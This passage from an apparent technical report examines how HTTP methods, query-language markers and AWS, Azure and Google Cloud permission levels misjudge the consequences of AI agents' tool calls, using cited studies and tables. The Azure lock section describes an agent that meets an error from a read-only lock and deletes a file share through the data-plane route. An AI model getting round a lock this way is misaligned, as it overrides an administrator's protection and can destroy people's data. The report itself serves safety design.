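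Researchers who study request forgery have produced better data, because they need to know which requests change something. For their 2019 paper *Mitch*, Calzavara, Conti and colleagues opened accounts on 60 popular sites and tried out functions such as liking a post or editing a profile. Two of the researchers labelled a request as sensitive if it made a security-relevant change that a logged-in user could see in the browser, so tracking and logging did not count. Of the 5,828 GET and POST requests, 939 were sensitive.

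Later researchers used this collection to ask how many state-changing requests were GETs. *A preliminary study on the adoption and effectiveness of SameSite cookies* (Compagna, Jonker and colleagues, 2021) combined a slightly different copy of it with requests gathered for the study from 23 sites. *The State of the SameSite* (Khodayari and Pellegrino, 2022) counted the GET requests in the original collection and also reported a much larger automated survey. The survey searched the pages of 922 popular sites for forms with an anti-forgery token and took the token as a sign that the form changed something.

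| Who counted | State-changing requests | Sent by GET |
|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and Pellegrino, from the 60-site collection | 939, labelled by hand | 121 (13%) |
| Compagna and colleagues, mostly from the same collection | 991, labelled by hand | 126 (13%) |
| Khodayari and Pellegrino, from their own survey | 6,951, inferred from tokens | 721 (10%) |

The first two rows rely on nearly the same evidence. The survey is independent of them, but it uses tokens, which are weaker evidence than a person's judgement because a developer can also put one in a search form.

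Khodayari and Pellegrino also directly tested a sample of 264 of the GET requests. They could forge seven, on four sites, because the sites did not check the token properly. The affected functions included deleting users' drawings on the art site Pixiv and removing investment portfolios on Investing.com. The researchers also resent 602 state-changing POST requests as GET requests and could forge nine of them (1.5%), on six sites. Those functions included changing invoices on PayPal and editing film watchlists on IMDB. Golinelli and colleagues could not collect such evidence of real changes because they did not log in. The sites may have fixed the faults since.

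#### The rate that a label needs

The table shows the percentage of state-changing requests that use GET. A builder deciding how to label GET needs the percentage of GET requests that change state. The two can be very different because sites receive so many harmless GETs.

At least about 1.8% of the GET requests in Compagna and colleagues' two collections changed something. The collections contained 7,869 requests from logged-in use, including 865 state-changing requests by methods other than GET. That leaves at most 7,004 GET requests, of which 126 changed something. The true share in the collections must be somewhat higher, because some of the 7,004 were POST requests that changed nothing.

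The share of GET requests that change something is probably lower in ordinary use. The collections were built by looking for functions that change things, and the larger one leaves out requests for images and scripts, which are almost always harmless GETs. About 30% of the state-changing GET requests in that collection only logged the user out, and logging back in takes a few seconds.

A 1.8% share of serious calls can still justify a high-risk label. Under the earlier threshold of c/(L + c), it does so if the average serious call does more than about 55 times as much harm as stopping a harmless one. Logging someone out does far less harm than that, while deleting someone's work could easily do more. The calculation leaves out GET requests that disclose data without changing anything.

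#### Programming interfaces

All these rates come from websites people use in a browser. Agents' tools more often call programming interfaces (APIs), for which there is much less evidence. Many APIs claim to follow REST, a design style in which each address identifies a resource and the HTTP method determines what happens to it.

Bogner, Kotstein and Pfaff (2023), in *Do RESTful API Design Rules Have an Impact on the Understandability*, tested rules including "GET must be used to retrieve a representation of a resource". They showed 105 people short API descriptions that either followed or broke a rule, and asked what each API did. For 11 of the 12 rules, people did significantly worse when the description broke the rule. This gives developers a reason to follow the rules, but it does not show how many do.

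Bogner and colleagues review several older studies that concluded that few real APIs are fully RESTful. Full compliance also requires responses to contain links to the next possible steps, so an API can fall short even if its HTTP methods are reliable labels. One of those studies, from 2016, examined more than 78 gigabytes of web traffic and found that most APIs used different HTTP methods for different operations. These findings don't establish how often GET requests have side effects.

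The newest automated test does not supply one either. Sahin and Arcuri (2026), in *Validating HTTP Semantics in REST APIs With Constructed Call Sequence Scenarios*, added nine checks to a tool that generates test requests, and found 166 faults in 36 existing APIs. One check looks for records that a client can still read after deleting them. None looks for changes caused by GET, although Sahin and Arcuri had come across APIs that wrongly create resources in response to GET. For that reason, they kept earlier GET requests when they shortened their test sequences.

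A check for such changes is hard to build because a tester who sees an API only from outside usually has to look for them by sending another GET request, which may itself change something.

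## What do POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE say about consequences?

The rule "GET is low risk and everything else needs review" puts a search for news articles, a bank transfer and the deletion of a customer in the same category. HTTP groups these requests together only because their methods aren't defined as safe. A builder who treats the lack of a safe label as evidence of harm will get many false alarms and still won't know which flagged calls deserve the most attention.

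### What POST requests carry

Fielding and colleagues list several uses of POST, including submitting a form, posting to a mailing list, creating a record and adding data to an existing one. A new record that only the user can see is easy to remove, but a message to a mailing list may reach hundreds of inboxes within a minute.

Many POST requests are searches whose terms are too long or too sensitive for a web address. The HTTP standard recommends that systems support addresses of at least 8,000 bytes, which is enough for about 1,600 four-digit customer numbers separated by commas. In an example from the IETF, a POST request to /feed carries the search terms in its body. About a quarter of the POST requests that Golinelli and colleagues captured seemed to be for searching or filtering.

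Other services use POST for everything. In a remote procedure call, a program runs a named function on another computer. Two common systems for this, JSON-RPC (on which MCP is built) and Google's gRPC, normally use POST when they run over HTTP, whether the function is called getBalance or closeAccount. Bogner and colleagues describe a four-level scale for how fully an interface uses the web's conventions. At the lowest level, every request goes to one address by POST, so the method gives no information about risk.

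Even careful developers need POST for actions other than creating, reading, updating or deleting a record. Bogner and colleagues give the example POST /servers/{serverId}/backups/{backupId}/restore. That call could repair a broken server or overwrite a week of good work with an old copy.

Web forms can send only GET and POST, so some frameworks treat a POST request with the extra field "_method=DELETE" as a deletion, according to http.dev's *DELETE*. A rule that labels POST as medium risk and DELETE as high would label that deletion medium. Some tool generators avoid this by marking every POST as destructive, but then they also flag searches sent by POST.

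### Better signals inside the request

Several of these systems have their own way to separate reads from writes, one layer below the HTTP method. GraphQL separates queries from mutations. OData, a standard for working with business data over the web, separates functions from actions. SPARQL, a language for databases that store facts as links between things, separates queries from updates. Protocol Buffers, the format developers usually use to describe gRPC services, has an option called idempotency_level.

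| System | Mark for reads | Mark for other calls | Who decides | What software can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphQL | Query | Mutation | The service's developer, who assigns each field to one type | Whether a mutation arrived by GET, but not whether a query writes |
| OData | Function, called by GET | Action, called by POST | The service's developer | Whether the HTTP method fits, but not what the function does |
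| SPARQL | Query, by GET or POST | Update, by POST only | The language's grammar | The type of every request, by parsing it |
| Protocol Buffers | No side effects | Idempotent, or unknown | The service's developer | Nothing about the function's behaviour |

The HTTP rules for OData and SPARQL in the table follow the summary by Golinelli and colleagues.

#### GraphQL

A program has to parse a GraphQL request to find its type. The draft *GraphQL over HTTP* (GraphQL, 2022) forbids servers from requiring different addresses for queries and mutations. Both are also sent in a field called "query", a name the draft acknowledges is misleading. One request can contain several operations, with a separate field, operationName, to select the one that runs. A labelling program that looked for the word "query" in the body would classify every mutation as a read.

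The main GraphQL specification requires every field to be free of side effects and idempotent, except the top-level fields of a mutation. This lets a server fetch a person's birthday and address in either order, or both at once. A mutation's top-level fields run one after another because their order can matter. In one of the specification's examples, a single mutation changes a birthday and then an address, so one HTTP request makes two writes.

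GraphQL does not check that queries only read data. It runs whatever function the developer wrote for each field. A query field called monthlyReport that also emailed the report to every manager would violate the specification, but it would still run.

Software can enforce the rule against sending mutations by GET, but only if it is programmed to check for them. Responder, a Python web framework, used to run any operation it received, including a mutation sent by GET that created a user. A malicious page could have triggered that mutation by loading the request's address as an image. Responder's developers fixed this by making the software parse each GET request, find the operation that would run, and return an error if it is a mutation. Apollo GraphQL's *Operation Request Format* describes a router (a program that passes requests to the services behind it) that accepts only queries by GET,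 so a GET request to that router is good evidence of a query.

#### SPARQL and Protocol Buffers

SPARQL's mark is the most reliable of the four because it doesn't rely on developers to keep their word. The query grammar has no commands for inserting or deleting facts, so a request accepted as a query can't contain one. Queries still carry a disclosure risk because they can make the database send part of its work to another server.

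The Protocol Buffers option is the weakest of these labels. A developer can mark a function as free of side effects, mark it as idempotent, or leave it at the default, "unknown". If the developer never used the option, the missing mark on getBalance does not suggest that the function changes anything. According to Google Cloud's documentation, software may use GET for functions marked as free of side effects and PUT for idempotent ones, instead of the default POST. In such a system, a risk label based on the HTTP method only repeats what the developer declared.

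These marks are most useful for preventing false alarms on harmless reads. They don't help identify disclosure risks, since a GraphQL query can export every customer's data. They also don't rank writes by severity. Changing a birthday and closing an account are both mutations, so the labeller still needs the operation's name and arguments.

### Overwriting with PUT and PATCH

PUT either creates something or replaces what was there. Creating a file is usually harmless, but replacing one can destroy the only copy of somebody's work. The HTTP standard requires the server to return status code 201 if a PUT request created something, and 200 or 204 if it replaced something. The code arrives too late to prevent a mistake, but someone labelling recorded sessions can use it to tell the two cases apart.

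A client can prevent a PUT from overwriting an existing resource by adding the header "If-None-Match: *". The server may then carry out the PUT only if nothing exists at that address yet.

Another header, If-Match, carries a tag that identifies the version the client last saw. If the content has changed since then, the server must not perform the request. Fielding and colleagues present this as protection against "lost updates", in which one client accidentally overwrites another's work, but it also makes recovery easier. Suppose an agent reads a price list, keeps a copy, and then replaces the list with a PUT request that includes the tag. If the request succeeds, the agent's copy matches the version it replaced. Without the tag, the request could overwrite a price correction that a colleague made after the agent read the list, and that correction may no longer exist anywhere. The two PUT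 requests can have the same address and content, and a label based on the method would treat them alike.

PUT can also delete data that the request omits, because the new content replaces all of the old content. An agent that tries to correct a customer's phone number by sending only the new number may erase the name and address.

PATCH avoids that problem by changing only part of a resource, but a small change can have large consequences. On GitHub, where programmers store and share code, a PATCH request to /repos/{owner}/{repo} can fix a typo in a project's description. Another PATCH request to the same path, with the field "private" set to false, can publish a company's confidential code. Setting the field back to true hides the project, but not the copies that strangers have made. A labeller has to read the body of each request to tell the two apart.

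### Deletion can be final or reversible

DELETE is harder to label than it sounds because a client can't tell from the method what will happen to the data. Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *9.7 DELETE* reproduces the 1997 web standard's rule, which let a server report success if it intended either to delete the resource or to "move it to an inaccessible location". The rule also let a person override the deletion. According to http.dev, a service today may respond to DELETE /api/users/123 by permanently erasing the user's record, archiving it or marking it as inactive.

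The server's response to a DELETE request seldom shows whether the deletion can be undone. Under the current standard, a 204 code means that the server has carried out the action, and a 202 means that it probably will. Neither code indicates whether the data goes to a recycle bin or is permanently erased.

Amazon's storage service S3 keeps earlier versions of files only if administrators turn on versioning for the bucket, the container that holds the files.

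| Request | Bucket without versioning | Bucket with versioning |
|---|---|---|
| PUT to the address of an existing file | The old content is gone | The old content remains as an earlier version |
| DELETE without a version number | The file is gone | S3 hides the file behind a "delete marker", which someone with permission can remove |

In the customer clear-out, the same DELETE request could therefore cause a permanent loss or a minor nuisance, depending on whether versioning is on, which the request doesn't show. If the agent adds a version ID to the request, S3 permanently removes that version even with versioning on.

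Whether an action can be undone therefore depends on the particular installation as well as the tool, so a label shipped with the tool can't capture it. A builder could check the S3 bucket's versioning setting before assigning the label, but would have to check again later, because administrators can suspend versioning or set S3 to delete old versions after a month. Even a versioned bucket fails one of Waghmare and Sufi's conditions for exact restoration if the agent's credentials don't permit restoring files.

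Training data usually doesn't show whether an action can be undone. A recorded session may contain a DELETE request and a 204 response, and two labellers could reasonably disagree about whether the action was reversible because one imagined a recycle bin and the other did not. The accurate label for recoverability would be "unknown". An agent deciding whether to ask the user first can reasonably treat "unknown" as "permanent", but recording it as "permanent" in the data would teach a model something that nobody observed.

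A DELETE request can undo a mistake. Fielding and colleagues mention that a client may be able to use DELETE to reverse an earlier PUT or POST that created something. If an agent creates a duplicate calendar entry and removes it a second later, the deletion carries little risk. A rule that marks DELETE as high risk would make the agent ask for permission to undo its own mistakes, or teach it to leave them in place.

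Reversible deletion is sometimes worse than permanent deletion. If a customer asks a company to erase their personal data and an agent moves the record to an archive, the data has not been erased and can still leak. A label that covers only recoverability would rate archiving as safer than permanent deletion.

### Idempotency keys prevent duplicates

Many payment companies let a client repeat a POST request after a lost connection without paying twice. The client generates a unique value, called an idempotency key, and attaches it to the request. Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, propose a standard version:

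1. If the server has not seen the key before, it processes the request normally.
2. If the key arrives again after the first request has finished, the server responds as if to a completed request, without repeating the work.
3. If the key arrives again while the first request is still running, the server returns an error.
4. If the key arrives with different content, the server also returns an error.

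Stripe, a large payment company, names its header Idempotency-Key. PayPal calls its header PayPal-Request-Id, and Square puts the key in the body of the request. The IETF working group published its first draft of a standard form in July 2021 (Jena and Dalal, 2021), and the October 2026 version is still a draft, which expires in April 2027. Jena and colleagues warn that a client can't assume an unfamiliar service will respect the key.

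Suppose an agent sends a supplier 900 euros, loses the connection, and repeats the request with the same key. The supplier receives 900 euros, not 1,800. But if the agent entered the wrong account number, a stranger receives the 900 euros, and the key does not help recover the money. In the earlier notation, the key ensures that f(f(s)) = f(s) but does not change f(s).

The agent also has to reuse the same key when it retries. If it loses track of its progress, restarts the task and generates a new key, the server treats the request as a second order. Services may also delete old keys, so a very late retry can count as a new payment.

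A service that requires an idempotency key is probably handling something important, because developers add support for keys where a duplicate request would be harmful. Lowering a call's risk label because it carries a key would therefore be a mistake. It is better to record the key separately, as information about whether the agent may retry the call.

### Eight requests

The eight requests below come from standards, documentation and public interfaces. A label based only on whether the method is safe puts them all in the same class. Adding idempotence splits the class, but it groups the harmless searches with the card payment and puts the possible erasure of a user in the idempotent group, which sounds less dangerous.

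| Request | Inherited label | Actual consequence |
|---|---|---|
| POST /feed, with search terms | Not safe, not idempotent | Returns matching articles and changes nothing |
| POST /graphql, with a query for one user's name | Not safe, not idempotent | Reveals a name and changes nothing |
| POST /graphql, with a mutation that changes a birthday and an address | Not safe, not idempotent | Overwrites two facts, which someone can restore if the old values exist elsewhere |
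| POST /v1/charges, at Stripe | Not safe, not idempotent | Takes money from a customer's card, though the company can usually refund it |
| POST /servers/{serverId}/backups/{backupId}/restore | Not safe, not idempotent | Brings back an old state and may destroy everything newer |
| PATCH /repos/{owner}/{repo}, at GitHub, with "private" set to false | Not safe, not idempotent | Publishes confidential code, which strangers may copy before anyone notices |
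| PUT /somewhere/fun, with a video of about 1.2 terabytes | Not safe, idempotent | Creates a file or replaces an existing one, possibly the only copy |
| DELETE /api/users/123 | Not safe, idempotent | Erases, archives or deactivates a user, depending on the service |

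## What do cloud permission access levels record?

AWS assigns access levels to its own permissions. A builder who bases risk labels on these levels relies on AWS's judgement instead of each developer's choice of HTTP method. Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud sort their permissions differently, so the same operation can get a different label from each provider.

### The five AWS levels

AWS's *Access levels in policy summaries* defines the levels and gives examples, many of them from IAM, the AWS service for managing users and their permissions.

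| Level | What the permission allows | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| List | Seeing which resources exist, but not their contents | s3:ListBucket |
| Read | Reading the contents and attributes of resources, but not editing them | s3:GetObject, s3:GetBucketLocation |
| Tagging | Changing only tags, the short notes that customers attach to resources | iam:TagRole, iam:UntagRole |
| Write | Creating, deleting or modifying resources | s3:CreateBucket, s3:DeleteBucket, s3:PutObject |
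| Permissions management | Controlling who has access within AWS services | s3:PutBucketPolicy, s3:DeleteBucketPolicy, most IAM actions |

The Tagging level covers only permissions that do nothing but tag. In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on temporarily. The permission iam:CreateRole lets its holder tag a role while creating it, but AWS puts it under Write because it also creates the role.

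The Permissions management level excludes network controls such as security groups, which determine what traffic can reach a cloud machine. Suppose an agent changes a security group so that anyone on the internet can try to connect to a company's database. That change counts as Write, so it is only medium risk under the rule that marks Write as medium and Permissions management as high.

A builder can't reliably guess a permission's access level from the first word of its name. AWS classifies iam:GetAccountSummary and iam:GetLoginProfile as List, and secretsmanager:ListSecretVersionIds as Read.

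### Summaries for administrators

Access levels help administrators check policies, the documents that grant or deny permissions. A policy can name hundreds of permissions, so AWS summarizes it in one line per service. For EC2, which rents out virtual machines, the line might be "Full: List, Read; Limited: Write". The policy then allows every List and Read permission for EC2, and at least one Write permission but not all of them. An administrator who wanted to give a reporting program read-only access can quickly see that this policy also grants write access.

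The summary shows the same "Limited: Write" for an S3 policy that allows only uploading files and one that allows only deleting buckets. This does little harm in a summary, because the administrator can open the full policy and check, but a model trained on the label alone can't distinguish the two.

AWS advises administrators to restrict or regularly monitor policies that include Permissions management. It gives no such advice for the other four levels and doesn't rank them by harm, so a builder who labels them low, medium or high risk is adding that ranking.

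### The machine-readable version

AWS publishes files that programs can use to look up its permissions. In June 2025, AWS (2025) announced that these files would include properties describing what each permission can do. There are four, each either true or false:

- IsList: the permission allows finding and listing resources without seeing their contents.
- IsWrite: it allows modifying resources, possibly including their tags.
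- IsPermissionManagement: it allows modifying IAM permissions or access credentials.
- IsTaggingOnly: it allows changing tags and nothing else.

There is no property for reading, so a permission is read-only when all four properties are false, as for s3:GetObject. One of AWS's example commands finds the permissions that can change S3 by selecting those with IsWrite set to true. It would skip a permission with no properties at all. If a builder then labelled everything the command skipped as low risk, a write permission with missing properties would get a false-safe label.

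More than one property can be true for the same action. The current reference pages also list iam:AttachRolePolicy as "Permissions management, Write" and iam:TagRole as "Tagging, Write". The simple rule therefore gives iam:AttachRolePolicy two labels, medium for Write and high for Permissions management. The builder has to check for Permissions management first, or the program may give attaching an administrator's permissions to a role the same label as uploading a file.

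AWS may not apply its own definition of IsPermissionManagement consistently. The definition mentions access credentials, but AWS lists iam:CreateAccessKey, which creates a new credential for a user, only under Write.

### From an API call to a label

Access levels classify permissions, not the API operations that an agent's tools call. An operation and a permission often share a name, but one operation can require several permissions. In November 2025, AWS (2025) added a mapping from operations to the permissions they require.

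Suppose a tool uses Boto3, AWS's library for the Python language, and calls create_secret to store a password in AWS Secrets Manager. A builder can find the label in five steps:

1. Look up Boto3's name for the service in AWS's mapping file, which gives the address of the file for Secrets Manager.
2. In that file, find the operation that lists create_secret as its Boto3 method. This is CreateSecret.
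3. Read which permissions the operation can require. They are secretsmanager:CreateSecret, secretsmanager:ReplicateSecretToRegions and secretsmanager:TagResource.
4. Look up the properties of each permission. If one belongs to another service, open that service's file as well.
5. Convert each permission to a risk label and keep the highest.

The first two permissions are at the Write level and the third is "Tagging, Write", so the simple rule labels the call medium risk. Looking up only the permission with the same name as the operation would also work here, but not for every operation.

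| Operation | Permissions it can require | Level from the matching name | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchGetSecretValue | BatchGetSecretValue (Read), GetSecretValue (Read), ListSecrets (List) | Read | Read |
| CreateSecret | CreateSecret (Write), ReplicateSecretToRegions (Write), TagResource (Tagging, Write) | Write | Write |
| CreateServiceLinkedRole | CreateServiceLinkedRole (Write), PutRolePolicy (Permissions management, Write) | Write | Permissions management |
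| ValidateResourcePolicy | ValidateResourcePolicy and PutResourcePolicy (both Permissions management, Write) | Permissions management | Permissions management |

CreateServiceLinkedRole creates a role that lets an AWS service act on the customer's behalf. Only the full lookup detects this change of authority. Both the shortcut and the full lookup wrongly label ValidateResourcePolicy as high-risk, although it only checks a policy before someone attaches it.

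Keeping the highest label can also overstate the risk of a particular call, because the mapping covers every permission an operation might need and a given call may need fewer. For example, S3's GetObject operation maps to six permissions, including one for reading old versions of a file, which a request for the current version does not use. The builder has to look at a call's arguments to find out which permissions it needs.

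AWS's mapping of operations to permissions is also incomplete. It does not yet cover the operations of every service, and it leaves out permissions needed when one AWS service calls another for the customer. An operation with few listed permissions may therefore trigger further actions in other services.

Some permissions don't correspond to any operation. One is iam:PassRole, which AWS puts under Write. It lets a user give a role to a service, which then acts with that role's permissions. No API call is named PassRole, so a builder who matches calls to permissions only by name will miss it. The mapping lists it as an extra requirement of operations such as RotateSecret, which replaces a stored password or key.

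### Microsoft Azure

Azure's permission names end in one of four words. Microsoft's *Understand Azure role definitions* matches each to one or more HTTP methods.

| Ending | HTTP method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| read | GET | Viewing a storage account's properties |
| write | PUT or PATCH | Creating or updating a storage account |
| delete | DELETE | Deleting a group of resources and everything in it |
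| action | POST | Restarting a web app |

A label based on these endings therefore mostly reflects the HTTP method and has the same weakness for POST. Microsoft's list of storage permissions uses "action" for checking whether a file path is available and for listing the copies of a storage volume, but also for returning a volume to an earlier snapshot. The list has two permissions for checking whether a storage account is available, one ending in "action" and the other in "read".

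Permission descriptions don't always show whether an action reads or changes something. Azure has permissions called queryNetworkSiblingSet and updateNetworkSiblingSet, and Microsoft describes both as "Query Network sibling set." A person or model labelling them from the descriptions alone would mistake the update for a read.

#### Managing a resource and using its data

Azure separates control-plane permissions, for managing resources, from data-plane permissions, for working with the data inside them. Someone with the Reader role can see that a storage account exists but, by default, can't open the files in it. AWS's Read level includes both s3:GetBucketLocation, which returns a bucket's region, and s3:GetObject, which returns a file's contents. Azure's distinction is therefore more useful for labelling disclosure risk.

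However, a control-plane permission can indirectly give access to the data. Azure storage accounts have access keys, which work like passwords. The Contributor role has no data-plane permissions, but it includes permission to fetch these keys, according to Microsoft's *Use the Azure Storage resource provider to access management resources*. Anyone who has the keys can read and change the stored data.

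Azure permission names have no separate ending for changes of authority. A builder can find many of the permissions that change authority by looking for names that begin with "Microsoft.Authorization", such as the permission to assign a role. Microsoft uses this prefix to stop users with the Contributor role from managing access, but it also has to exclude a few other permissions by name, including one for sharing collections of machine images.

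#### Azure's read-only locks

Azure uses HTTP methods to decide which actions to block. An administrator can protect a resource from accidental changes with a read-only lock. The lock blocks POST requests along with other changes, which Microsoft's *Lock your Azure resources to protect your infrastructure* warns can have unexpected results.

| Request | With a read-only lock | Why |
|---|---|---|
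| Fetch a storage account's keys | Blocked | Microsoft made this a POST request to protect the keys |
| Check the health of the servers behind an application gateway | Blocked | It happens to use POST |
| Start a virtual machine | Blocked | It uses POST |
| Delete data from a database on a locked SQL server | Allowed | The lock covers only the control plane |

The health check is a false alarm and the database deletion is a false-safe result. For a file share, which is a folder that several people can use, the result depends on the operation used to delete it. Azure offers a control-plane operation and a data-plane operation, and the lock stops only the control-plane one. An agent that gets an error from the control-plane operation and then tries the data-plane one would delete the share despite the lock.

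Microsoft departs from the usual convention by using POST to fetch keys. The request only reads, but Microsoft chose POST because the keys are sensitive and the lock would block the request. A builder who corrected the label to "read-only" would remove that protection.

### Google Cloud

Google Cloud names permissions by service, resource and verb, as in compute.instances.list and compute.instances.stop. According to Google Cloud, permissions usually correspond one to one with its API methods. The verbs can be more informative than a broad class such as Write. Google's Secret Manager, for instance, has separate verbs "disable", "destroy" and "setIamPolicy".

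This scheme has no access level for each permission. The closest equivalent is Google's set of basic roles:

- Reader covers read-only actions that don't affect state.
- Writer adds actions that change state, including creating and deleting most kinds of resources.
- Admin adds further, more privileged permissions.

Older versions of these roles are called Viewer, Editor and Owner. A builder could label each permission by the lowest basic role that includes it. These labels would partly measure how much Google trusts the holder of each role, which differs from whether an action reads or writes.

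### Fetching a secret from three providers

All three companies offer a service for storing secrets such as passwords. If a builder labels reads as low risk, other ordinary operations as medium, and anything Google reserves for Owners as high, an agent's retrieval of a stored password gets a different label on each company's service.

| Provider | Permission | How the provider classes it | Inherited label |
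|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | secretsmanager:GetSecretValue | Read | Low |
| Azure | Microsoft.KeyVault/vaults/secrets/getSecret/action | Action, on the data plane | Medium |
| Google Cloud | secretmanager.versions.access | Included in Owner, but not in Editor or Viewer | High |

Even within Azure, the risk label depends on whether the builder bases it on the permission or the HTTP method. The permission to get a secret ends in "action", which normally means POST, but the example request in Microsoft's *Get Secret* uses GET. A label based on the method would therefore be low risk.

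Google seems to have considered disclosure when designing its Secret Manager Editor role. According to Google Cloud's *Access control with IAM*, someone with that role can delete a secret but can't read its value. Google isn't this cautious everywhere, though. Google Cloud's *Service Usage roles and permissions* lists a role called API Keys Viewer that includes apikeys.keys.getKeyString, the permission to fetch a key, whereas Azure withholds storage keys from its Reader role.

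Because of these differences, a model trained on sessions from all three clouds would be given low, medium and high labels for nearly identical actions. It might learn to be careful with Google but not with AWS.

### What the levels add to HTTP methods

The most useful addition is AWS's separate class for actions that change permissions. In S3, uploading a file and replacing a bucket's access policy are both PUT requests, so they would get the same label based on HTTP method. AWS classifies the upload as Write and the policy change as Permissions management, so a builder can require approval for the policy change without interrupting every upload.

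Access levels also work where the HTTP method doesn't indicate risk. AWS's *Calling the IAM API using HTTP query requests* explains that IAM accepts both GET and POST for every action, with the action's name in the request. A GET request can therefore give a user administrator permissions. The rule "GET is low risk" would mislabel that request, but AWS classifies the permission it needs, iam:AttachUserPolicy, under the Permissions management access level.

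AWS access levels don't record whether an action can be undone. AWS lists 23 permissions for Secrets Manager, 11 of them at the Write level. Those 11 include both secretsmanager:DeleteSecret and secretsmanager:RestoreSecret, which cancels a deletion, so an agent's mistaken deletion and the call that reverses it get the same label.

AWS keeps information about recovery outside its access levels. A request to delete a secret can either set a waiting period, during which someone can restore it, or specify immediate deletion with no recovery. Administrators can write policies that depend on this choice through the conditions RecoveryWindowInDays and ForceDeleteWithoutRecovery. A builder could check the same two request arguments and give immediate deletion a higher label.

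In Azure, ranking permissions by the last word of their names can put deletions in the wrong order of risk. Deleting a key vault, which holds secrets and encryption keys, uses a permission that ends in "delete". Azure can keep the deleted vault for a time, and purging it for good uses a separate permission, which Microsoft's *Azure built-in roles for Security* lists as Microsoft.KeyVault/locations/deletedVaults/purge/action. A rule that labels "delete" as high risk and "action" as medium would give the permanent deletion the lower label.

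## Which consequences do cloud access levels miss?

A rule that marks List and Read as low risk and Write as medium risk mislabels actions in both groups. Some reads expose data, return credentials, delay other people's work or cost money. Write actions range from creating an empty storage bucket to permanently deleting a message. Security specialists have studied these risky reads for more than a decade, because AWS publishes a ready-made policy called ReadOnlyAccess, and many companies attach it to the accounts of staff and outside firms without checking what it permits.

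### Reads that disclose data

AWS created the ReadOnlyAccess policy in February 2015 and describes it as giving read-only access to its services and resources. Customers can attach the policy but can't edit it. Version 188, which AWS published in July 2026 (AWS's *ReadOnlyAccess*), has more than a thousand entries. Some name a single permission, while others use an asterisk to cover several. For example, s3:Get* covers every S3 permission whose name begins with "Get".

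The policy shows which permissions AWS calls read-only across a whole account, though it doesn't match the List and Read access levels exactly because AWS chooses the policy's permissions separately. A builder who gives an agent this policy might reasonably label every call the agent can make as low risk.

Campus Explorer found AWS's ReadOnlyAccess policy too permissive, according to Alestic's 2015 blog post *AWS IAM "ReadOnlyAccess" Managed Policy Is Too Permissive (For Us)*. The company wanted people in read-only roles to see how its systems fitted together, but not to read the data inside them. It therefore attached a second policy, DenyData, which blocks them from reading data such as database records, stored files and queue messages. This works because a denial in AWS always overrides a grant.

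The DenyData list had 19 entries after its last update, in 2023. ReadOnlyAccess still grants all of them except secretsmanager:GetSecretValue, which retrieves a stored password.

Alestic also notes that outside firms often ask for ReadOnlyAccess so they can suggest ways to save money or improve security. An agent that helps a company understand its AWS bill might get the same policy. It could then open customer files in S3, although it needs only the billing data.

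Montoro and colleagues at the security firm Tempest reviewed version 86 of the policy in 2022. They started with Cloudsplaining, a free tool that Salesforce wrote to find AWS policies that grant more than they need to. The tool flagged 13 risky permissions in ReadOnlyAccess, and the Tempest team found another 28. All 41 are still in version 188, either by name or through an asterisk. They include these six:

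| Permission | What it can return |
|---|---|
| s3:GetObject | The contents of stored files |
| dynamodb:Scan | Every record in a database table |
| ec2:GetConsoleScreenshot | A picture of a running machine's screen |
| lambda:GetFunction | Details of a program, including a link to its code |
| cloudtrail:LookupEvents | A history of changes to the account and who made them |
| ssm:GetParameter | A stored setting, which may be a password |

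Neither list is complete. More than half of the DenyData entries are missing from Tempest's longer list, including the permissions to receive queue messages and to read log entries directly. Montoro acknowledges this by giving the count as "at least" 41. If a builder corrected the labels on one list and left every other read at low risk, some of those low-risk labels would still be wrong.

People also disagree about what belongs on such a list. In a companion post, *AWS IAM "ReadOnlyAccess" Managed Policy Is Missing Features*, Alestic complained that AWS had left out some useful reads, including cloudtrail:LookupEvents. AWS later added that permission, and Tempest then listed it as a risk. Its access level is the same for an auditor who needs the account's history and an intruder who uses that history to learn who works there and when.

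### What AWS promised

AWS's reference guide says that access levels can "help you understand the level of access that an action grants", but AWS never offered them as risk ratings. The harm depends on what a customer has stored. The permission s3:GetObject might return a holiday photo or a hospital's patient list, and AWS can't account for that difference in a label that applies to every customer.

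Its critics largely accept this. Montoro stresses that administrators who attach ReadOnlyAccess without studying it are at fault, and Alestic says that Amazon isn't wrong but has a slightly different idea of "read-only". The AWS question-and-answer site, re:Post, recommends another ready-made policy, ViewOnlyAccess, for customers who want to let someone see which resources exist without reading the data in them.

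This is a good defence of the access levels, but AWS has used the term "read-only" less consistently. The permission to retrieve a secret has the Read level, yet AWS left it out of ReadOnlyAccess, presumably because secrets such as passwords are too sensitive. In November 2025 AWS created a policy called AWSSecretsManagerClientReadOnlyAccess, which lets its holder retrieve and decrypt secrets. A builder who labelled every policy with "ReadOnly" in its name as low risk would therefore give the same label to a policy that excludes access to those secrets and one that grants it.

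### Reads that return credentials

Nine of the 41 permissions on Tempest's list return a password, a token or some other means of access. These reads don't change anyone's permissions, so AWS has no reason to classify them as Permissions management.

Credentials differ in how much access they give. ecr:GetAuthorizationToken returns a token that gives access to a store of packaged software for 12 hours, and cognito-identity:GetCredentialsForIdentity returns credentials for whichever identity the caller names. Other permissions are less alarming than they sound. The password that ec2:GetPasswordData returns for a Windows machine is encrypted and useless without the matching key, and credentials from sts:GetSessionToken give callers no powers they didn't already have.

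A call labeled "low risk" can return a working password or other credential. When an AI agent makes the call, the result usually becomes part of its transcript, which the company may store, show to support staff or use to train another model. Anyone who reads the transcript may be able to use the credential until it expires. Even a weak credential therefore creates a problem for an agent that a human administrator might not have.

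A password's protection can also depend on where a developer stores it. AWS customers can keep passwords in Secrets Manager or in Parameter Store, a service for program settings. ReadOnlyAccess does not let its holder read the secrets in Secrets Manager, but it does let them read parameters. SpecterOps' *AWS ReadOnlyAccess* (2021) reports that the security firm's team had recently used permissions for this group of services to gain further privileges in an AWS account. ReadOnlyAccess is also enough to decrypt a parameter encrypted with the default key, so encryption helps only if the customer has chosen their own key.

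Salesforce's Cloudsplaining tool ranks these risks in almost the opposite order to a label based on access levels. In a sample report, Salesforce (2024) rates exposed credentials as high severity, data exfiltration (copying data out) as medium and infrastructure changes as low. That order makes sense if the main worry is a thief with stolen credentials, who can often do the most harm by getting more of them. But an agent can also do harm by mistake, and an accidental deletion may matter more than a password that nobody else sees. A builder would therefore need to adjust the ratings somewhat before using them for agents.

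### A second route to the same information

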